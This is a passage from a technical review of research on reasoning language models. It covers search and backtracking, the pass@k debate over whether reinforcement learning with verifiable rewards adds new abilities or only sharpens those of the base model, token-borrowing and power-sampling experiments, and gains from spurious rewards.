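They also noticed that o1's published reasoning jumped between ideas and repeated itself much like their flattened trees, and hypothesized that OpenAI had trained it on examples of search. They did not claim that o1 ran a tree search while answering. The resemblance is weak evidence even for their hypothesis about training, because R1-Zero developed similar habits without such examples. Lambert saw a similar habit in Tülu 3, which repeatedly wrote phrases like "wait, let me check that" when his team ran RLVR on it for longer than was useful.

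Including failed attempts in the training text does not guarantee better answers. Xiang and colleagues trained a model to revise its solutions until it was confident. The model wrote an average of 2.45 solutions to the easiest problems and 5.84 to the hardest, but accuracy improved by only 2%. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) notes that the value of backtracking depends strongly on the task and the training data.

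### How systematically the models explore

A systematic solver keeps track of which options it has tried and which remain. Lu and colleagues tested whether reasoning models do this on eight kinds of task with fixed procedures, and found that they often "wander". On the puzzle with 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found the solution. Another repeated the same two failed ideas 90 times and ran out of tokens. Both had their earlier attempts available in the text, but neither reliably used them to avoid repetition.

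The researchers use a simple model to explain why such lapses may go unnoticed. Suppose a problem requires $d$ two-way choices and has $m$ solutions, and let $q$ be the chance that the solver does not overlook the branch it needs at a given choice. Its chance of success is

$$p=1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q$ = 0.95 and ten solutions, the solver almost always succeeds at a depth of 5 and succeeds 99% of the time at a depth of 20, but only 57% of the time at a depth of 50. With a single solution, it succeeds 81%, 38% and 8% of the time at those depths. Shallow tests with many solutions can therefore hide a serious weakness. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but in a real tree they often share branches.

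The standard for systematic exploration is also strict. A chain of reasoning fails if it contains even one unnecessary step or does not reach a solution, so most human work on a hard problem would fail too. The models had to write their reasoning in a prescribed format, which may have hurt their performance.

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Go problems in which the solver must find the key move in a local fight. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of easy problems when choosing from four moves, but only 19% of hard ones when it had to find the move itself. The researchers also reconstructed a search tree for each model from the moves it considered in its text. Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, wrote about 31,000 tokens on an easy problem without options, but its tree had only about 25 nodes.

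Bai and colleagues rated each search by how little effort went to wrong moves, whether the model tried the right move first, and how early it considered that move. Most models scored closer to an unguided search program than to KataGo, a Go program guided by a neural network. But the rating depends on knowledge of Go as well as search, so a model that recognized the right move at once and considered nothing else would get a top score without searching. For closed models, the researchers could analyze only summaries of the reasoning.

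Reasoning training seems to improve exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that R1 came close to human performance in a game about discovering new combinations of elements, and that it repeated fewer known combinations than conventional models. It still did worse than o1 and retried failed combinations more often than people did.

### Which systems search, and whether they are still language models

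| System | Exploration in training | Tree search while answering | Choice among samples | Backtracking in one chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | No | Only if a user adds it | Yes, but not systematically |
| o1 | Yes | Apparently not | For some reported scores | Yes |
| o3 preview on ARC | Yes | No good evidence | Yes, among 6 or 1,024 | Probably |
| Stream of Search | Yes, in its last stage | No | No | Yes |

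A network that explores during training can still be a language model. Developers also used reinforcement learning in RLHF, and critics such as Marcus still treated the resulting models as language models. A network that backtracks in its text can be a language model too, since the Stream of Search network learned to backtrack by predicting the next token, before any reinforcement learning.

In tree search and repeated sampling, a separate program decides which text to keep, so the model is part of a larger system. The o3 preview with many samples was such a system, so it was not a pure language model by LeCun's definition. But the network inside it is still a language model, as GPT-4o was when OpenAI took a majority vote among its answers. R1 needs no such program, so search is no reason for critics to deny that it is a language model.

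## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

R1-Zero solves far more AIME problems on a single attempt than its base model, V3-Base. Training may have given it solutions that V3-Base could never have written, or it may only have made V3-Base's rare right answers common, an effect researchers call sharpening. To find out which, researchers let a model try each problem many times, both before and after training.

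### The pass@k test

The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in an exam. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. After reinforcement learning, the model has an 80% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, which gives it a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@256 of 50%. The trained model is 20 times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 35 attempts.

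Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ samples would include a right one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are right, for example, the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to open models that other teams had trained with RLVR. They compared models before and after this training on six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The starting models were three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on the AIME and typically 128 on the easier sets.

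The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern was similar in programming and in visual mathematics, where the starting models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

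Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives percentages at several points during that training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
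| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The losses at k = 256 were small at first and grew with training. At 150 steps, models trained with three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested scored very slightly above the base model on the new problems. The later losses may partly come from repetition, since with 128 problems per step, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times by step 450.

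Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve. Their test can show an expansion beyond the base model's abilities, because a Qwen model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k. But they infer the limit from the models they tested, and they leave open whether much longer training would exceed it.

### How training loses rare solutions

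Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can also make some of them disappear. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this loss to small groups of samples. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but 92% of training groups of 8 attempts will contain no right answer to learn from. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's output less varied, so the rare solution can vanish before training has ever reinforced it.

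Zhou tested a remedy on the same Qwen model. If none of eight samples from the base model solved a problem, training stopped rewarding answers to it and instead penalized the model for drifting from the base model. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 over ordinary GRPO in three separate runs, so at least some of the shrinkage comes from how developers run RLVR and is avoidable. The remedy does not add new solutions, and Zhou does not claim it does.

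### Lucky guesses

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of picking the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model may therefore appear to solve a problem when it has only guessed the answer.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind right answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one correct chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six, but the hand-checked samples were tiny. They also removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. The programming results are less likely to be guesswork, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

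Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are right. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by the DAPO method. They used a small model distilled from R1 to check each chain of thought several times.

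On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The benefit of training was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

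This weakens the AIME part of Yue and colleagues' case but does not show that the base model lacked the ability. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution. It also had to reject incomplete reasoning, so a base model that skipped steps could lose credit for a solution it had mostly worked out.

Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of all reasoning chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, sound chains get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favors sound reasoning even though it checks only the answers. This requires sound chains to succeed more often than unsound ones, but in the maze experiments by Kambhampati's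 group, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy while valid search records became rarer. The argument also assumes that the model already writes some sound chains, so the improvement it describes is a form of sharpening.

### Longer training and combined skills

The case for new abilities began with *ProRL* (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team saw new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had ended before the models could explore fully.

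Other researchers looked for new abilities that combine old ones. Suppose a model can reverse a word and delete its vowels, but fails when asked to do both in sequence. If reinforcement learning teaches it to chain the two operations, it has gained a useful ability without learning a new operation. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., ICLR 2026) reports a result of this kind. *Select and Improve* (2026) summarizes the finding as showing that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine elementary skills it already has.

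*Select and Improve* found a stricter condition in tests on chains of small algebra problems, where each problem used the result of the one before. When fine-tuning had included two-problem chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems. When fine-tuning had included only separate problems, reinforcement learning on the long chains brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part.

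Several experiments suggest that practicing skills separately is often not enough to solve problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills more than training on individual skills improved the combined tasks.

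Training on combined problems can improve accuracy on larger combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. However, these are average scores on single attempts. A model that already succeeds 40% of the time can solve many of these problems, so the gain is compatible with sharpening.

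In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) give better evidence that training changes what a model can do. They trained models on Countdown, the number puzzle used in the Stream of Search experiments, and recorded the structure of each solution. The trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on, and used arrangements of operations absent from training. They learned balanced solutions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. Solutions with most of the operations nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained fragile.

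### A controlled experiment

In most of these studies, nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own networks, each with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems. A typical problem asked for the number of animals in a zoo, given how the numbers in different enclosures were related. They set the difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and a program checked every step as well as the answer.

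Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it used.
- On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points. The base model could solve some of these training problems, but only rarely.
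- The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, on which the base model had scored close to zero even with 128 attempts.

Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the conflicting results. Yue and colleagues mainly used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities mostly used artificial tasks that were rare in the base model's pretraining.

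Pass@128 can rise without the model gaining a new ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 5% per attempt, its pass@128 rises from 47% to almost 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are more convincing evidence of a new ability because the base model almost never solved them.

In a related experiment, reinforcement learning worked in a new setting only if the model had seen enough examples of that setting in pretraining, though simple ones were sufficient. The researchers moved the same arithmetic from one setting to another, such as from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning failed when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the trained model could solve problems with up to 20 operations in that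 setting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an extra phase of next-token prediction on harder material before reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, models trained with both phases scored 10.8% higher on the hardest problems than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Researchers who compare a finished commercial model with its original base model could therefore attribute abilities to reinforcement learning that came from mid-training.

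### How sharper steps open up longer problems

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that sharpening can itself produce new abilities. If a problem takes $N$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the model solves it with probability $p^N$. A modest improvement in each step therefore has a large effect on a long problem. A model that gets each of ten steps right 60% of the time solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves it in about 60%.

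The table shows what this means for pass@k.

| Steps | Success at 60% per step | Success at 95% per step | At least one success in 1,024 tries at 60% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 77% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 36% | 4% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 21% | 0.02% |

If the problem takes ten steps, Yue and colleagues would call the improvement sharpening, because the weaker model can also solve it. If it takes 30 steps and nothing about the individual steps changes, the weaker model would fail their test almost every time, while the stronger one would succeed about once in five attempts.

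Wang and colleagues use a much looser definition of inability. They treat a problem as unsolvable if a model's chance of solving it is below about 2.3%, because a model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a lower chance than that. Their main example is a five-step problem on which each step succeeds 30% of the time, giving a 0.24% chance overall. Such a model would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time, although they write that it would score zero in 128. Under a stricter definition, some of what they count as new ability is sharpening, which makes the model more likely to reach solutions it could already find.

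Their experiment is still informative. They invented four algebraic systems so that pretraining could not have covered them, and trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations. They then tested the models on problems with two to five operations. Some problems they had classed as unsolvable became reliably solvable. The success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximizes the average reward, which can rise even if performance on a few problems falls.

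The success of single-step training conflicts with *OMEGA*. One likely reason is that the algebra problems specified the operation at every step, so the model only had to perform each one more accurately. In most mathematics, the solver also has to choose the steps, and accurate execution doesn't help a model that never generates the right one. The formula $p^N$ also leaves out error correction. A model that corrects its errors can do better than the formula predicts, while one that builds on an early misunderstanding may fail on every attempt.

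### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most of this evidence concerns training on base models or specially built networks, but developers often continue reinforcement learning on a model that already writes long chains of thought. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared each of 20 released models trained this way (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the reasoning model it started from. Each model answered every physics and mathematics problem eight times within a fixed token limit.

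Yang splits the change in pass@1 into three parts that sum exactly to the total: finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong all eight times. The subtraction matters because either model can fail all eight attempts by chance on a problem it can solve.

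For example, suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. If training raises the share of finished attempts to 90% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 72%. Someone comparing only the two scores might think the model had become much better at physics.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens, they closed most of the gap with the trained models. Sixteen of the trained models came from starting models that seldom ran out of tokens at the limit used in training. On the main physics set, these sixteen gained an average of 3.2 percentage points from reliability and only 0.2 from finishing.

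Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and found that only five were real improvements in physics. The starting model solved many of the others when given more attempts. In another check, a person confirmed ten steps that appeared in a trained model's solution but not in the failed attempt it was compared with. Nine of these steps appeared in other samples from the starting model.

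This is strong evidence that these training runs mostly improved the use of existing knowledge. Problems easily counted as beyond the starting model because it had only eight attempts at each, yet the trained models still solved few of them. But the starting models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, mostly through distillation, so the results don't show how much reinforcement learning would add to a network trained only to predict text.

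Reach also excludes problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for most models, and a third where the token limit was tight. Counting them would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a successor to ProRL trained for 3,000 steps. ProRL v2 also accounted for two of the five confirmed physics improvements, but across the models, longer training did not predict greater reach. Four of the five largest models had slightly more reach on physics than any smaller one, but part of this difference came from how the grading program treated the form of their answers.

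### What a frontier-scale test would need

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of RLVR stop at 32 billion parameters because of the cost. The training runs are also short. The longest that Yue and colleagues ran themselves used about 460,000 solutions, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's base model is also about 20 times larger than the biggest they tested. If the results of Zhang and colleagues carry over to large models, a developer who keeps supplying problems at the edge of a model's ability could also get further than one who trains repeatedly on the same 2,000 problems.

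The claim that a base model "could have" produced a solution also means less as the number of attempts grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would form a correct proof given an astronomical number of samples, so they restrict their claim to a practical number of attempts. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 10 billion tokens for one problem, and someone would still have to recognize the right answer among the attempts. For a user with an unsolved problem, a model that needs a million attempts is nearly the same as one that cannot solve it.

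A convincing test would compare a frontier developer's saved versions of a model from before and after each phase of training, to separate the effects of mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The problems would be written after the training data cutoff, be hard enough that the base model fails on most of them, and have answers that cannot be guessed, such as proofs that a program can verify. The two models being compared would get the same generous token limit, and the researchers would state in advance how many failed attempts count as being unable to solve a problem. They would then sample many more answers to every problem that only one model had solved.

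A large company could afford the test. Drawing 10,000 samples of 20,000 tokens on each of 100 problems takes 20 billion tokens per model, about a tenth of the maximum R1-Zero could have generated during training. Outsiders cannot run the test on OpenAI's reasoning models because the company keeps their base models private. V3-Base and R1-Zero are the most obvious pair for independent researchers to test, although even R1-Zero's training was small by later standards.

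## What reinforcement learning changes in a model's output

To find which parts of a trained model's text make it more accurate, researchers have changed how a base model writes without retraining it, and measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning they could reproduce. Counting solved problems does not identify those parts.

### Borrowing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

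They then had the two models write solutions together. At each position, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If they matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's token, and both models continued from there. The base model wrote about 96% of the text, yet accuracy reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. This share is imprecise because there were so few problems (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) had earlier swapped tokens in both directions between 32-billion-parameter models, and Zhang and colleagues describe its finding as similar.

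A small share of borrowed tokens can still change a solution considerably. The combined solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them borrowed, and everything the base model wrote after a borrowed token depended on it. In one solution, the base model had just added 404 and 405 to get 809 when the borrowed token "Wait" led to a check for double-counting, most of which the base model wrote itself. The combined solutions were also almost twice as long as the base model's usual 3,248 tokens and nearly as long as the trained model's 6,504.

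Every combined solution began with the borrowed word "Alright", so the researchers tested how much that word contributed on its own. The table shows the main results on the 120 problems.

| How the text was produced | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | – |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice wherever the models differ | 14.74 | 51% |
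| Trained model's top choice wherever the models differ | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 100% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | Below the base model |

The borrowed tokens after the opening added 5.2 percentage points, more than the opening did. In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were openings or words that signal reflection, like "Wait".

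The rule for "Wait" inserted the word whenever the base model wrote a section heading right after a formula. A variant inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, and all 282 solutions with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per solution, so the word itself does no harm, but it has to come at a point where checking is useful.

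### Openings that trigger reasoning

In other experiments, the opening of the answer accounted for nearly the whole gain from reinforcement learning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of each answer. For the open model Olmo-3-7B, starting with a period, two line breaks and "Okay" raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Reinforcement learning increased the frequency of the effective opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen.

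Harder problems cannot fully explain why "Alright" helped less in the other study, because it also raised Qwen3-14B to the level of its trained version on AIME 2024. But Wang and colleagues had trained that version only on MATH problems, for 300 steps. Training on harder problems might have improved more of the later choices.

"Okay" begins 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training set and retrained the model, answers that began with "Chicken" were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. This fits Kambhampati's claim that text can help a model without meaning anything relevant. But "Chicken" helped by starting a written solution, so the result does not show that the rest of the solution was meaningless. The effect also depends on the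 model, since the researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the gain from the base model's own probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the chance that the base model writes a whole solution $x$, their method aims to produce it with probability

$$\pi(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

They found that $\alpha=4$ worked best. A solution that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

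Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make output less random, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins with A 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. It begins with B the other 60% of the time and has two equally likely continuations, so each complete text beginning with B has a 30% chance. With $\alpha=4$, sampling at the corresponding low temperature chooses B about 84% of the time, because B is the likelier opening. Power sampling chooses A about 61% of the time, because A leads to the likeliest complete text.

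Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the formula. Their program has the model write a block of text, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after it. A rule that favors more probable text determines whether the program keeps the new version. The program repeats the rewriting and selection before moving to the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

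The sampling method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the GRPO version, which had trained only on mathematics. Simply sampling at a low temperature reached 69.0% on MATH-500, so most of the improvement on that test did not require the more elaborate method.

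Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains when they compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.58% with power sampling and 10.00% without it. On AIME 2025, power sampling raised the model's score from 9.58% to 13.75%, but always taking the most likely token gave 13.33%. Power sampling lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on both AIME exams.

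The approximation may explain part of the failure. On the AIME, power sampling raised the share of solutions with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more solutions ended in repetition. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from rewriting at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. Zhang and colleagues tried rewriting only where they predicted that training had changed the model most, and got no improvement on the AIME.

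Power sampling can also favor wrong solutions, however well it is approximated. If the base model writes a correct solution 1% of the time and a particular wrong one 5% of the time, power sampling with $\alpha=4$ makes the wrong one 625 times as likely as the correct one. RLVR can favor the correct one because it checks the answer. The AIME results therefore count against the idea that a base model's own probabilities are enough to pick out good solutions, but they do not rule out sharpening guided by a reward.

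### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise some models' accuracy even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, according to the first version of the paper's abstract for the latter figure.

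This is surprising because random rewards favor no solution over any other, so the average policy gradient is zero. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which can amplify habits the model already has. With a 20% limit, clipping stops a token at 1% probability from rising past 1.2%, but a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Random updates can therefore strengthen common behavior more easily than rare behavior. In Qwen, one such common behavior was reasoning in the style of computer code.

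*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains from spurious rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new, uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that spurious rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers.

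*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination doesn't explain everything, because its training problems do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen's data. But a model trained on clean problems could still recall answers to a contaminated test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a second cause. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, so the training prompts contained no problems. When the strings were accompanied by an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

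*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. A large improvement on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned mathematics, especially when the model is Qwen2.5-Math. Karan and Du's best-known result used that model and test, so the same caution applies to it.

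### Habits that base models already have

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that models improved more from reinforcement learning if they already showed four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of these habits enabled large gains in models that had lacked them, which is good evidence that the habits help cause the improvement.

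Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether training creates such habits or improves their timing. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's text into 5 to 15 kinds, based on patterns in the model's internal values. For each kind, they fitted a vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step when added to its internal values. As the base model wrote, they used the reasoning model's internal values to choose which vector to add wherever the two models preferred different next tokens.

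Adding the vectors to only about 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on three mathematics tests for four models trained by reinforcement learning. For four models distilled from R1, the method recovered only 11%. Some of the distilled models had gained far more from their training, but the difference also appears at 32 billion parameters, where the gains were similar. At that size, the method recovered 59.8% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and 14.8% of the gain from distillation. In tests on two models, adding a randomly chosen kind of vector recovered at most 28%, so it mattered which kind was added.

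Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. The low figure for distilled models could instead mean that the vectors failed to capture what those models had learned. The vectors also partly reflect the reasoning model, because the researchers fitted them to predict its next tokens. The failure of the "Wait" rule supports the view that timing matters, but many of the borrowed tokens are ordinary words, which suggests that training changes more than the timing of a few behaviors.

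### Where training narrows the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's solutions more alike. In sets of 16 AIME solutions, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings from Qwen3-4B-Base, 3.2 from the trained model and 9.7 from the combined system. With 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Training can therefore improve individual choices while reducing variety, which hides part of the benefit.

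Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown puzzles, where a program can list every solution, to locate the loss more exactly in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. For example, one group of solutions for making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 begins by multiplying 4 by another number. Between steps 50 and 275 of one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

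The trained model could still complete some of the solutions it had stopped starting. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a solution from a rarely chosen group, the model completed a solution in that group 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without help. At training step 50, it had done so only 11.3% of the time with help, so further training had improved the later steps of solutions while narrowing the range of first steps. Combining some layers of the late network with layers from training step 50 increased coverage of solutions by 37% without reducing accuracy.

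The untrained model, however, found only 9.7% of the solutions, slightly fewer than the final model, because it rarely produced an answer in a valid format. Training first enabled the model to find many solutions, but the model stopped finding most of them as training continued.

### Whether the internal values change

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) studied 13 versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved during reinforcement learning. Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the network's internal values. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 across the versions, with no clear trend. Another probe scored 0.93 at telling early versions from late ones at the final answer, but did little better than chance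 at the reasoning steps.

This suggests that training did not improve the model's internal record of its mistakes, at least on grade-school arithmetic. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain, and the earliest version had already been trained for 200 steps. A probe also shows only that information is present, so a model could still learn when to check its work by learning to act on the same information more often.

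### Is learning when to use a skill a new ability?

A model can have every part of a method and still be unable to carry it out. With ten kinds of step and 100 points at which to choose one, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences, and most of them would be useless. In Zhang and colleagues' work, finding where a decision mattered was much easier than making it well. The base model's uncertainty predicted where training had changed it most, but its own top choices at the points of disagreement added only 1.5 percentage points to the benefit of the opening, while the trained model's added 5.2.

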